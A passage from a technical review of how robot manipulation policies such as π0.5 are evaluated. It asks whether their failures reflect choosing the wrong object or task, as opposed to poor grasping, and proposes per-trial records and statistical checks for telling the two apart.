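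The test with swapped cans gives clearer evidence. The one-layout policy had practised gripping both cans and reaching both places, yet it succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain most of its failures. Chen and colleagues trained separate four-layout policies for this test and left out the swapped layout, so none of the policies had practised it.

### Whether to call it a goal

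The reason for calling these behaviours goals is that they are flexible. The robots correct for different starting positions, track an object that has moved a little and finish the task. Some of their preferences are for objects rather than places. Li and colleagues' policies kept choosing the same kind of block although the blocks started all over the table. A list of coordinates could not produce that pattern, and the description "it takes the red block" predicts the behaviour well.

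The case against goal pursuit is that the robot's flexibility often ends about where its training did. π0.5 adjusts when an object is shifted 10 cm but misses most objects moved more than 30 cm. It will pick up the wrong kind of object because that object is in the usual place, and it sometimes joins pieces of two tasks. The experiments with π0.5's two routes suggest that competing influences direct the arm, rather than a single outcome organising its movements. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the same alternative for future general AI systems, whose behaviour might come from competing heuristics that particular contexts trigger.

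Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement could objectively settle which goal a system is pursuing. A behavioural test compares what a system does with what it would do if it were pursuing some goal, so the result depends on which goals the evaluator considers and how specific they are. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They argue that looking inside the system does not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide which internal states count as which goals.

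Robots raise the same difficulty. "Put the soup in the basket" and "put whatever stands in the soup's place in the basket" describe the training demonstrations equally well. But they predict different behaviour when the soup and the milk trade places, so an experiment can show which prediction is better. The evaluator chooses the descriptions, but that choice doesn't affect how well each one predicts new trials.

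A different approach avoids naming the unintended goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a system performs a task with how well it could perform if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random actions. The work on π0.5's two routes allows a rough version of this for a robot. By amplifying the helpful route and suppressing the other, Zhang and colleagues raised success on Object tasks with swapped positions from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining the policy. If random actions almost never succeed, the unmodified policy's score is at most

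$$\frac{16.6\%}{40.8\%} \approx 0.41.$$

The true score could be lower, because the adjusted policy may not have used all its capabilities either. The result also supports one condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, that a small adjustment can bring out the skill needed for the intended task. It doesn't establish the other, that the robot's behaviour fits some unintended goal.

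### What follows for evaluation on either reading

An evaluator who wants to know what went wrong has to record both which object the robot took and where that object was, whether the robot has a goal or a routine. If Chen and colleagues had recorded only the position, they could not have distinguished a preference for an object from a preference for its position.

Evaluators should also record the distance of each shift. Testing only short shifts would make π0.5 seem to find objects reliably, while testing only long ones would make it seem hardly able to adjust at all.

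The same repair also may not work on two policies that behave similarly. The adjustment that raised π0.5's rate of reaching swapped objects from 22.0% to 52.6% raised π0's only from 0% to 1.2%. Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know whether the policy can locate the requested object.

The two readings predict different behavior in a new room. A robot pursuing the goal "bowl on the cabinet" should look for the bowl and move it to the cabinet, even from an unfamiliar shelf. A robot following a routine is more likely to reach towards the usual spot and take whatever is there, which could be a knife or a full glass.

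## What trials on physical robots have recorded

Fang and colleagues used less-practised instructions, and Chen and colleagues swapped cans, to expose wrong choices by physical robots. Researchers who test physical robots for other reasons, such as comparing models or trying out a cheap arm, mostly describe handling failures, partly because their tests gave the robot fewer chances to choose wrongly and partly because of how they labelled the results.

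### Four policies on a low-cost arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on an open-source tabletop arm that is less precise than research arms. Three of them, π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X, are vision-language-action models. The fourth, ACT, learns by imitation without a pretrained vision-language network.

The robot had to move a pen from left to right, put a pink block in a plate and remove the other blocks, pack snacks into a box, and insert a pen into a holder. Yu and Qiu recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Each policy then attempted each task 20 times, for 320 trials in all. They labelled the failures with four categories:

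- **Grasp instability:** the robot failed to get or keep a grip.
- **Repetition loop:** it repeated movements without making progress.
- **State mismatch:** it acted as if the scene were in a different state, for example by trying to carry an object it had failed to grasp.
- **Precision misalignment:** it missed a position that the task required it to hit exactly.

They count state mismatch as the semantic class of failure. For the execution class, they average the rates of grasp instability and repetition loops.

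| Policy | Successes out of 80 | Semantic, share of failures | Execution, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 98% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 70% | 94% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 62% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 45 | 46% | 91% |

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution was the main source of failure. The robots did have trouble gripping, since 171 of the 181 failures include grasp instability. But the two classes don't separate wrong choices from poor handling. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failed trial one main label, yet the shares in each row add up to far more than 100%. In the packing task, all 59 failures are labelled as grasp instability, repetition loop and state mismatch at once.

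The semantic class also combines different problems. It includes state mismatches, such as when a robot reaches for the pen, the correct object, but misses it and then moves its empty gripper to the right place. Yu and Qiu don't say who assigned the labels or whether a second person checked them.

The block task came closest to testing which object a policy chooses, and the policies succeeded in 3 of 80 trials. Failures include both selecting the wrong block and handling a block badly, and there is no separate count of each. The instruction always asked for the pink block, so a policy that ignored the instruction and always took the pink block would have passed.

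Yu and Qiu also noticed in preliminary experiments that robots could sometimes complete tasks about colours or spatial relations by linking images to movements, without the understanding the tasks were meant to test. They therefore organised the benchmark around execution.

The trials also recorded whether a robot recovered after something went wrong. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 opportunities and Wall-X in 8 of 39, compared with 2 of 31 for ACT and 1 of 31 for SmolVLA. A robot that drops a pen and picks it up again gives some evidence that it is pursuing an outcome. Recording which object it returned to would make that evidence more useful.

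### Hovering over the right object

Morin, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Scene Policies*, tested π0-FAST and π0.5 without giving them any demonstrations of the test tasks. Both models had trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one standard set-up with a Franka arm, and the tests used the same set-up. The 15 requests included opening a drawer, pressing a key on a keyboard and telling left from right. Each model attempted each request ten times, for a total of 150 trials per model. Overall, the models succeeded in about 20% of trials.

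A human evaluator sorted the outcomes by what the robots did. Gripper problems were by far the most common failure. Some robots hovered around the correct object without grasping it, and others made part of the movement in the air above the keyboard. Morin and colleagues suggest that these robots understood the request but misjudged depth or were too cautious about collisions, either of which would make these capability failures.

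The researchers also gave partial credit, starting with a quarter of a point when the gripper came close to the relevant object. π0-FAST made some progress in 67% of cases and π0.5 in 75%. As with INT-ACT's intention score, coming close to an object is weak evidence that the robot chose it when there was little chance of approaching the wrong one, as with a request to open a drawer.

Both models made wrong choices, struggling with requests that depended on left and right, near and far, or small and large. A toy carrot also often distracted π0-FAST. Requesting every object in turn, as Li and colleagues did in simulation, would show whether π0-FAST had a fixed preference for the carrot.

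The evaluator had to infer these choices from the robots' movements. Morin and colleagues' own system makes the choice explicit, because a language model selects an object from a list and separate software plans the movement. This let them trace failures to particular steps, and they attributed 31 failures to perception. In one example, the keyboard was upside down, and the space bar's usual location influenced where the vision model looked for it. If a VLA had reached for the wrong key, its movements alone would not have revealed this cause.

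### Scoring the choice on its own

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, scored the robot's choice of object separately from task success in its own tests. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) put five objects in front of a wheeled, two-armed robot in kitchens that were not in its training data, then told it to move one of them, with instructions such as "put the scissors in the drawer".

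The language following rate measures how often the robot selected the requested object, and the success rate measures how often it put that object in the right place. The researchers estimated that a policy that couldn't interpret the command would select the right object about 20% of the time. They also placed the requested object farther away than the other four, so a robot that took the nearest object would do worse.

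Both rates rose as the researchers increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104. They rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones, such as a funnel and safety goggles. π0.5 followed instructions slightly more often than an improved version of π0, and much more often than the original π0.

When Black and colleagues left web data out of training, the average score on the four household tasks in the main evaluation did not change significantly, but the robot became significantly worse with unfamiliar objects in the five-object test. The household tasks gave it little chance to choose wrongly. For example, one began with a single item of clothing on the floor, and another required the robot to put all the dishes in the sink.

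*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger evaluation, with 4,284 trials of seven policies on DROID robots at seven universities, but its evaluators didn't score choice separately. They made up their own scenes and instructions, and compared two policies at a time without knowing which they were. They gave each trial a progress score from 0 to 100, recorded which policy they preferred and wrote down why.

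A robot that hovers over the right cup and one that delivers the wrong cup could both score 0 for progress. The evaluator might prefer either one, because the instructions don't specify a basis for the preference. Of the three records, then, only the written explanation is likely to show the difference. Atreya and colleagues used a language model to turn these explanations into a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, with links to videos. Someone could still count the wrong choices by watching the stored videos.

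*APT* also reports physical trials, where it describes wrong choices but doesn't count them. After 30 demonstrations per task, π0.5 moved familiar objects to the right place in 27 of 30 trials, but succeeded in only 36 of 80 trials with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained with *APT*'s method succeeded in 29 of 30 and 61 of 80. When π0.5 failed, it sometimes couldn't pick up the requested object and sometimes grasped a different one. In a cluttered scene, it mistook an eggplant for grapes of a similar colour.

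Another of the *APT* tests provides better evidence of a goal failure. The robot had to store some objects in a box, close the box and then put another object on a plate. π0.5 could do both jobs when given the instructions one at a time, but when a single prompt contained both, it nearly always failed, typically by trying to put all the objects in the box. A lack of skill can't explain much of this difference, although the policy may have been unable to process a longer instruction.

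### Choosing a weight in simulation

In *Labference*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted correct choices and completed tasks separately. They recorded some pilot trials on a physical robot, but the counts come from a simulator.

Each trial began with an unlabelled sample on a scale. The robot had to read the scale, work out how much more was needed to reach a target, and add the right weight from a set of 10, 20, 50 and 100 g. The researchers trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 180 demonstrations each. They also tested a system in which a GPT model controlled the arm.

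| System | Trials | Selected the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A random choice among the four weights would be right 25% of the time, so neither VLA did better than chance. π0.5 nevertheless completed 8 of the 10 trials in which it chose correctly. In one failed trial, the scale read 170 g and the target was 180 g, but π0.5 added the 100 g weight. GR00T added the 50 g weight in a similar trial.

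The GPT-driven system, by contrast, always chose correctly, and the researchers link its failures to grasps that let the weight slip or fall. Each trial took about 30 minutes of computation for 50 seconds of movement, and the simulator paused while the model was computing.

Choosing the wrong weight isn't necessarily evidence of an unintended goal. The VLAs had to read a display and subtract one number from another, and they may have lacked either skill. Repeatedly choosing the same weight would be better evidence. The *Labference* researchers observed this pattern but had not yet counted how often it occurred. They plan to give the VLAs the scale reading or the correct choice and see whether they then select the right weight.

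### Why the results cannot be pooled

These studies all tested versions of π0.5, but reached very different conclusions about how it fails:

| Test of π0.5 | Failures | Wrong choice | Right choice, poor execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-practised tasks on a Franka arm (Fang and colleagues) | 99 | 55% | 43% |
| Choosing a weight in simulation (*Labference*) | 42 | Up to 95% | 5% |
| Fifteen requests on a Franka arm (Morin and colleagues) | About 120 | Less common | Most common |
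| Four tasks on the SO-101 arm (Yu and Qiu) | 35 | No separate count | No separate count |

The first row counts unrequested tasks, both completed and attempted. The second row gives an upper limit because the robot may have selected nothing in some of the 40 trials without a correct selection.

Pooling the first two rows would give up to 94 wrong choices in 141 failures, or 67%. If *Labference* had included 100 trials instead of 50, with the same rates, the pooled figure would be 73%. The pooled figure therefore depends partly on how many trials each team ran.

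As in the simulated studies, the shares of handling failures and wrong choices also depend on the scenes and the training data. Yu and Qiu, for example, used an imprecise arm, which makes handling failures more likely, and one fixed instruction per task, which hides many wrong choices.

The studies also use different denominators. For example, Jiang and colleagues reported wrong choices as a share of all their physical trials, while Yu and Qiu reported percentages of failures only. Comparing policies within one study avoids many of these problems, provided that the labels separate errors of choice from errors of execution.

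### Comparing failures in simulation and reality

Comparing the same policy in a simulator and on a physical robot would remove some of these differences. Hickok labelled failures in both settings, but used two copies of a model, each trained on different data. Tseng and colleagues compared the same policies on a physical robot and in generated video. Neither comparison shows how a policy's failures change when the policy moves from its training simulator to a physical robot.

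Researchers already have much of what they would need for a related comparison using the DROID set-up. Yang and colleagues closely matched RoboLab's simulated cameras to those of the physical robot and tested policies trained on DROID recordings. RoboLab logs each grasp of a wrong object. If RoboArena's evaluators recorded the first object each robot grasped, researchers could compare wrong choices in simulation and on physical robots. However, because these policies learned from physical demonstrations, the comparison would test how well the simulator reproduces their failures, not how failures change in sim-to-real transfer.

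A newer simulated benchmark shows what such records can add. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, put several possible tasks in every scene and checked whether a robot that failed the requested task had completed another. Their language following rate is the share of completed tasks that were the requested one, or S/C in the notation used earlier. Dividing the success rate by this rate gives an estimate of any-task completion:

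| Test of π0.5 | Success | Language following | Any-task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new surrounding objects | 62.8% | 87.6% | 72% |
| New positions | 68.6% | 84.5% | 81% |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 76.9% | 72% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 81.5% | 57% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 60% |

π0.5 completed some task about equally often in the last two tests, but its success rate was 20 points lower with new kinds of object. The lower success rate therefore came mainly from completing the wrong task. With new kinds of object, the robot completed an unrequested task in about 33% of trials, more often than it completed the requested one.

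Wilcox and colleagues report that MESA and RoboArena rank policies in broadly the same order. But RoboArena has no equivalent of MESA's language following rate, so this agreement doesn't show that a physical robot would complete the wrong task as often as in MESA.

A full study of sim-to-real transfer would train a policy in simulation, leave it unchanged, and run it from matching arrangements of objects in both settings. Researchers would request each object in turn and record the first object the robot grasped, every task it completed and the point at which it failed. They could then compare matching trials:

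| In simulation | On the physical robot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the requested object | Drops the requested object | Differences in friction, weight or motor control |
| Delivers the requested object | Delivers another object | The new conditions changed the robot's choice |
| Delivers the wrong object | Delivers the same wrong object | The error was already present before transfer |
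| Delivers the wrong object | Delivers the requested object | Something specific to the simulation misled the robot |

The second row could be goal misgeneralization, or the robot might have mistaken one object for the other in the real camera images. Researchers would also need to repeat each arrangement several times in each setting, because a policy's choices can vary between identical trials. Otherwise, they could mistake that variation for an effect of transfer.

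## Why robot evaluations rarely record what the robot did instead

A matched test in simulation and on a physical robot would need a record of which object the robot took and which task it finished, but few published evaluations keep one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained in 2024 that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They also found that papers seldom describe the failures.

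### What papers report

The claim that evaluations rarely record what the robot did instead of the task is a judgement from reading the literature. There seems to be no published count of how many papers describe what a robot did when it failed. The closest is a survey in *PhAIL* (2026) of 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs on physical robots, but it counted statistical practices rather than failure descriptions. The papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals.

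Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, also say that failure descriptions are less common than success rates. To show both to people who aren't roboticists, they used 16 tasks from three published evaluations. For two of the three, they asked the original researchers for the data and videos, then wrote the failure descriptions themselves from the videos. The participants valued these descriptions highly.

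Some tests do not record which wrong choice the robot made, even when they are meant to measure how well it chooses. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a test in which the robot must pick up the cube of a named colour, but the only metric is the success rate.

Sorting failures into categories doesn't show that a robot handled the wrong object if no category covers that error. *RoboRSI* (2026) used fixed rules to sort 5,008 failed trials into categories such as grasping, placement, reachability and "premature completion", in which the controlling agent declared success but the simulator reported failure. That last category could include agents that delivered the wrong object and declared themselves finished, along with agents that stopped halfway. Yu and Qiu's four failure labels for the SO-101 arm don't include a wrong object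 either.

Recent benchmarks record more of what the robot did. RoboLab logs wrong-object grasps, MESA checks whether the robot completed another task, and ManipScope logs which objects moved. But the main results don't always include this information. Yang and colleagues' main results table for RoboLab lists success, partial credit, smoothness and speed, but not wrong-object grasps.

### Why the records are missing

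The best-documented cause is that the simulator's code usually tests only the requested task's goal predicate. If nobody saved the positions of the other objects, an evaluator can't later determine what happened. *RoboAware* (2026) reports this problem in its own trials on LIBERO-PRO and RoboTwin, where 37.7% of the failures could not be classified because the saved records lacked the detail needed to distinguish errors of perception, planning, control and success checking.

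Scene design probably contributes too. Many scenes, such as those in LIBERO's Object suite, have only one trained task, so the benchmark has no second predicate to run. The design is documented, but its effect on what researchers record is an inference. For pick-and-place tasks, a designer can easily add predicates by reusing the existing one with each of the other objects. If the task is to put the soup in the basket, the simulator can also test whether the milk is in the basket.

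Someone has to watch a physical robot to record what it did. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that reviewing every trial by hand is laborious, since one experiment can produce hundreds or thousands. But often a person already watches the trials. In *F4R* (2026), an evaluator who doesn't know which method controlled the robot watches each video and marks it as a success or a failure, counting ambiguous cases as failures. Also writing down which object the robot took would add little work.

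Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the evaluator answer a short list of yes/no questions during each trial, because someone is usually there to supervise the robot anyway. They tried this on a task in which two arms flip and serve a pancake. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but the answers showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It then usually failed to lift the pancake. A question about which object the robot picked up first would fit on the same list.

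Leaderboards may also discourage fuller records. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* reports that they rank policies by counting the verdicts of success checkers. A team therefore can't improve its rank by showing that its failures were wrong deliveries. Any effect on what researchers save is an inference.

Finally, engineers can often improve a policy without knowing why it failed. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) describes more demonstrations and further training as the usual remedy when a policy fails at one step of a task. This can work without a diagnosis, as it did in physical tests by Fang and colleagues, who built LIBERO-CF. Such gains probably make diagnosis seem less urgent, but no study has tested this.

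### Errors in automatic event logs

Automatic logging would save much of the labour, but the rules for detecting a wrong object are error-prone. Abbas and Seraj used RoboLab's events to sort the failures of π0.5 on 16 tasks, with 16 trials of each. They classed 82 of the 159 failures as "wrong object first". An audit in their companion study found that RoboLab over-counts wrong-object events, so they treat these numbers as upper limits.

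Results from one task suggest that the error can be large. The instruction was "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", and 8 of the 14 failures are listed as "wrong object first". But in a closer study of the same task, the robot went for the cube first, as instructed, in 63 of 64 trials. These were different trials, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

An evaluator can also log an event correctly but mistake its cause. In the same task, the robot typically lifted the cube a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl, which looks like a poor grip. Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 of these moments with the same images and random noise, changing only the instruction. When they moved the phrase "in the bowl" next to the mention of the cube, the policy let go in at most three of the 21. In full trials from 64 starting states, the clearer wording raised successes from 13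 to 57. The robot therefore had the skill to carry the cube, and an evaluator who counted every drop as a capability failure would have misdiagnosed the problem.

Other rules have different weaknesses. In one ManipScope study, Li and colleagues counted the first object touched with at least 0.1 newtons of force as the robot's choice. That is about the weight of a 10-gram object, so brushing against a block on the way to another one can count. Their 5 cm displacement rule excludes light touches, but it records no choice if the robot completes the task without moving any candidate. It also misses a wrong grasp if the robot drops the object after 3 cm.

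Saving every object's position throughout the trial is safer than saving only a count of events, because an evaluator can later apply a corrected rule. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), for example, an AI agent wrote detectors that search the recorded scene states for particular kinds of failure and check whether the policy recovered.

### Vision-language models as judges

For physical trials, many researchers now ask a vision-language model to judge the video. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for different kinds of failure. They took 611 simulated trials in which three policies tried to pick an object out of clutter, and gave each trial one of five labels by hand. They then showed each model a picture of the target and eight frames from the trial, and asked it to choose among the same labels. The table shows the results for the two best models.

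| Label assigned by hand | Trials | Gemini 3.1 agreed | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched no graspable object | 177 | 87 | 98 |
| Wrong object | 157 | 126 | 104 |
| Right object, failed grasp | 159 | 22 | 98 |
| Right object, collision with clutter | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Success | 92 | 77 | 12 |
| All trials | 611 | 313 (51%) | 315 (52%) |

Always choosing the most common label would have been right 29% of the time, so the judges extracted some information. Gemini 3.1 identified 80% of the wrong-object trials, but it gave the wrong-object label to 257 trials and was mistaken in 131 of them. In most of those 131, the robot had touched nothing or had fumbled the right object.

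These errors distort a figure a developer would want, the share of failures that involve the wrong object. That share is 30% by the hand labels (157 of 519), 61% by Gemini 3.1's labels (257 of 418) and 32% by Gemini Robotics-ER's labels (191 of 590). Gemini Robotics-ER's figure is close to the hand-labelled one, but 87 of its 191 wrong-object labels were mistaken. These false alarms roughly cancelled out the cases it missed, which might not happen with another policy.

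The hand labels are also an imprecise measure of which object the robot chose. Guru and colleagues counted any contact with another object as a wrong-object trial, so some of the 157 may have been accidental bumps in a crowded scene.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on the simpler question of whether the robot had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them physical. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success. They were nearly perfect when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact.

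This is mildly encouraging for detecting wrong deliveries, which usually involve a large, visible movement. But *FailBench* doesn't test that directly, because it excludes planning failures, where the intended action was wrong from the start. Both studies used models older than Gemini 4, and current ones may do better. For now, a judge's labels need checking against a hand-labelled sample from the same robot and tasks.

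### Scoring each requirement separately

In simulation, an evaluator can get more detail without a judge. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that measures how far each requirement is from being met. The evaluator writes the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each requirement gets a score that is positive when it holds and negative when it doesn't. If a goal has *k* conditions with scores $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$, its own score is that of the worst one:

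$$\rho_{\text{goal}} = \min(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k).$$

The separate scores can distinguish failures that a benchmark treats as identical. In a task that involved stacking three bowls, π0.5 failed six times and received the same partial credit each time. In one of these trials, the arms stacked the bowls correctly but didn't return to their starting positions. In another, the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over.

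The scores also show that some pass/fail results are doubtful. In a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, π0.5 failed 5 of 50 trials, but in all five it missed by less than 4 mm and both mugs were resting on their plates. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 trials of the same task, but when Mensah and Kress-Gazit let those trials run for one more second, the goal held throughout that second in only 16. In one case, a mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug again.

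The scores don't record what the robot did instead of the task. In another LIBERO task, the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One failure scored −14.9 mm because the pudding landed near the basket's edge. Another scored −448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. The large negative number means only that the pudding was far from where it should have been, and a robot that never moved could get much the same score. Identifying the carton required looking at the scene.

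An evaluator could fix this by adding a requirement about the carton. The language has an operator for "at some point", whose score is the highest value reached during the trial:

$$\rho_{\text{carton delivered}} = \max_t \; \rho_{\text{carton in basket}}(t).$$

A positive value would show that the carton had been in the basket at some point. Repeating this for every loose object would turn a measure of distance from the requested goal into a record of what the robot delivered. So far the tool works only in simulation, where it can read exact positions.

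### How many failures an evaluator needs

Even with perfect labels, a typical experiment produces too few failures to give a precise breakdown. Suppose a robot attempts 50 trials and fails 20, and in 12 of those failures it delivered the wrong object. The wrong-object share of failures is 12/20, or 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples, is

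$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, *n* is the number of failures and *z* is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 20$, this gives 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. Wrong deliveries could therefore be a clear minority of the robot's failures or more than three quarters of them.

The success rate in this example is also 60%, but its interval is narrower (46% to 72%) because it uses all 50 trials. Wrong deliveries make up 24% of all trials (W), with an interval of 14% to 37%. So the evaluator can be fairly confident that the robot delivers the wrong object in at least one trial in seven, but can't say whether that is its main problem.

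Estimating the share of failures to within about 10 percentage points would take about 92 failures, or 230 trials at this failure rate. For a policy that succeeded in 97% of trials, it would take about 3,100 trials. Failures are therefore hardest to characterise in the policies that score best. Evaluators can get around this by choosing requests that make a wrong choice more likely, as in the tests with new instructions.

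The interval also assumes correct labels and independent trials. If only half of the 12 wrong-object labels were right, and the evaluator had missed no others, the true count would be 6 of 20, or 30%, which is below the interval. Physical trials may not be independent. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that they often share a set-up, an operator or a long continuous run. Such dependence usually makes the real uncertainty larger.

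### The case for the success rate

The success rate is easy to measure, and laboratories can compare it without agreeing on what counts as a fumble or a wrong choice. Non-experts also understand it. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, participants reported more trust and confidence in robots with higher success rates.

Policy rankings based on success rates can stay the same even when the success checkers contain errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks and found 61 defects across 49 of those tasks. Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts but left the rankings unchanged in all three benchmarks. Someone who only wants to know which policy is best may therefore not need more detail. Scores on single tasks are less reliable. X-VLA's success rate on a bell-pressing task fell from 95% to 20% after the repair.

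A label for why a robot failed is usually easier to dispute than a verdict on whether it succeeded. Abbas and Seraj acknowledge that no independent rater checked the causes they assigned. But people can disagree about success too. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that three of its authors disagreed about a trial in which a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two considered the trial a failure and the third considered it a success.

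Measuring a success rate also takes more trials than one might expect, because a single pass or fail contains so little information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which it took 80 trials to establish a difference between two policies with pass/fail scoring, but only 18 with a continuous progress score. That is a good argument for partial credit, but scoring progress on the requested task still doesn't show wrong deliveries.

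In simulation, researchers can keep the success rate and log the other tasks as well. Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured how much time this adds on 36 LIBERO tasks. At each step, the policy took 15.7 ms and the simulation took 7.2 ms. Reading the simulator's state added 3.3 ms, and evaluating the requirements added 0.5 ms. Further predicates could reuse the state reading, which accounts for most of the added time. Monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18% and didn't change any of the robot's actions. Jang and colleagues, who tested policies with empty instructions, already ran all ten Goal predicates after every step.

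The larger burden is writing and checking predicates for scenes that have only one task. An evaluator must also count only predicates that become true during the trial, since some, such as "the drawer is closed", can be true from the start. Faulty predicates would produce false reports of wrong deliveries, just as they produce false reports of success.

### The smallest useful record

For pick-and-place tasks, five records per trial would be enough to separate most wrong deliveries from most handling failures:

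| Record | Simulated trial | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact text the policy received | The exact text the policy received |
| Start | Saved starting state and random seed | Photograph of the table |
| First choice | First object grasped, or moved at least 5 cm | First object gripped or clearly pushed, written down by the evaluator |
| Outcome | Every task predicate that became true, and when | Whether the requested task succeeded, and where each moved object ended up |
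| Raw evidence | Positions of all objects and the gripper, with contacts | Video showing the whole table |

Evaluators have to take the text from the policy's actual input to catch faults like the one in LIBERO-PRO's evaluation program. They should record the robot's first choice and the outcome separately, even when the robot succeeds. In one successful RoboLab trial, the robot also put an orange nobody had asked for in the bin.

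The simulator can fill in its whole column automatically. On a physical robot, the evaluator would have to write perhaps two more lines per trial. If the request was "put the plate on the cabinet" and the robot delivered the bowl, those lines would be "bowl" and "bowl on cabinet". A second person should label a random sample of the videos without seeing the evaluator's labels, and the paper should report how often the two agreed next to the counts.
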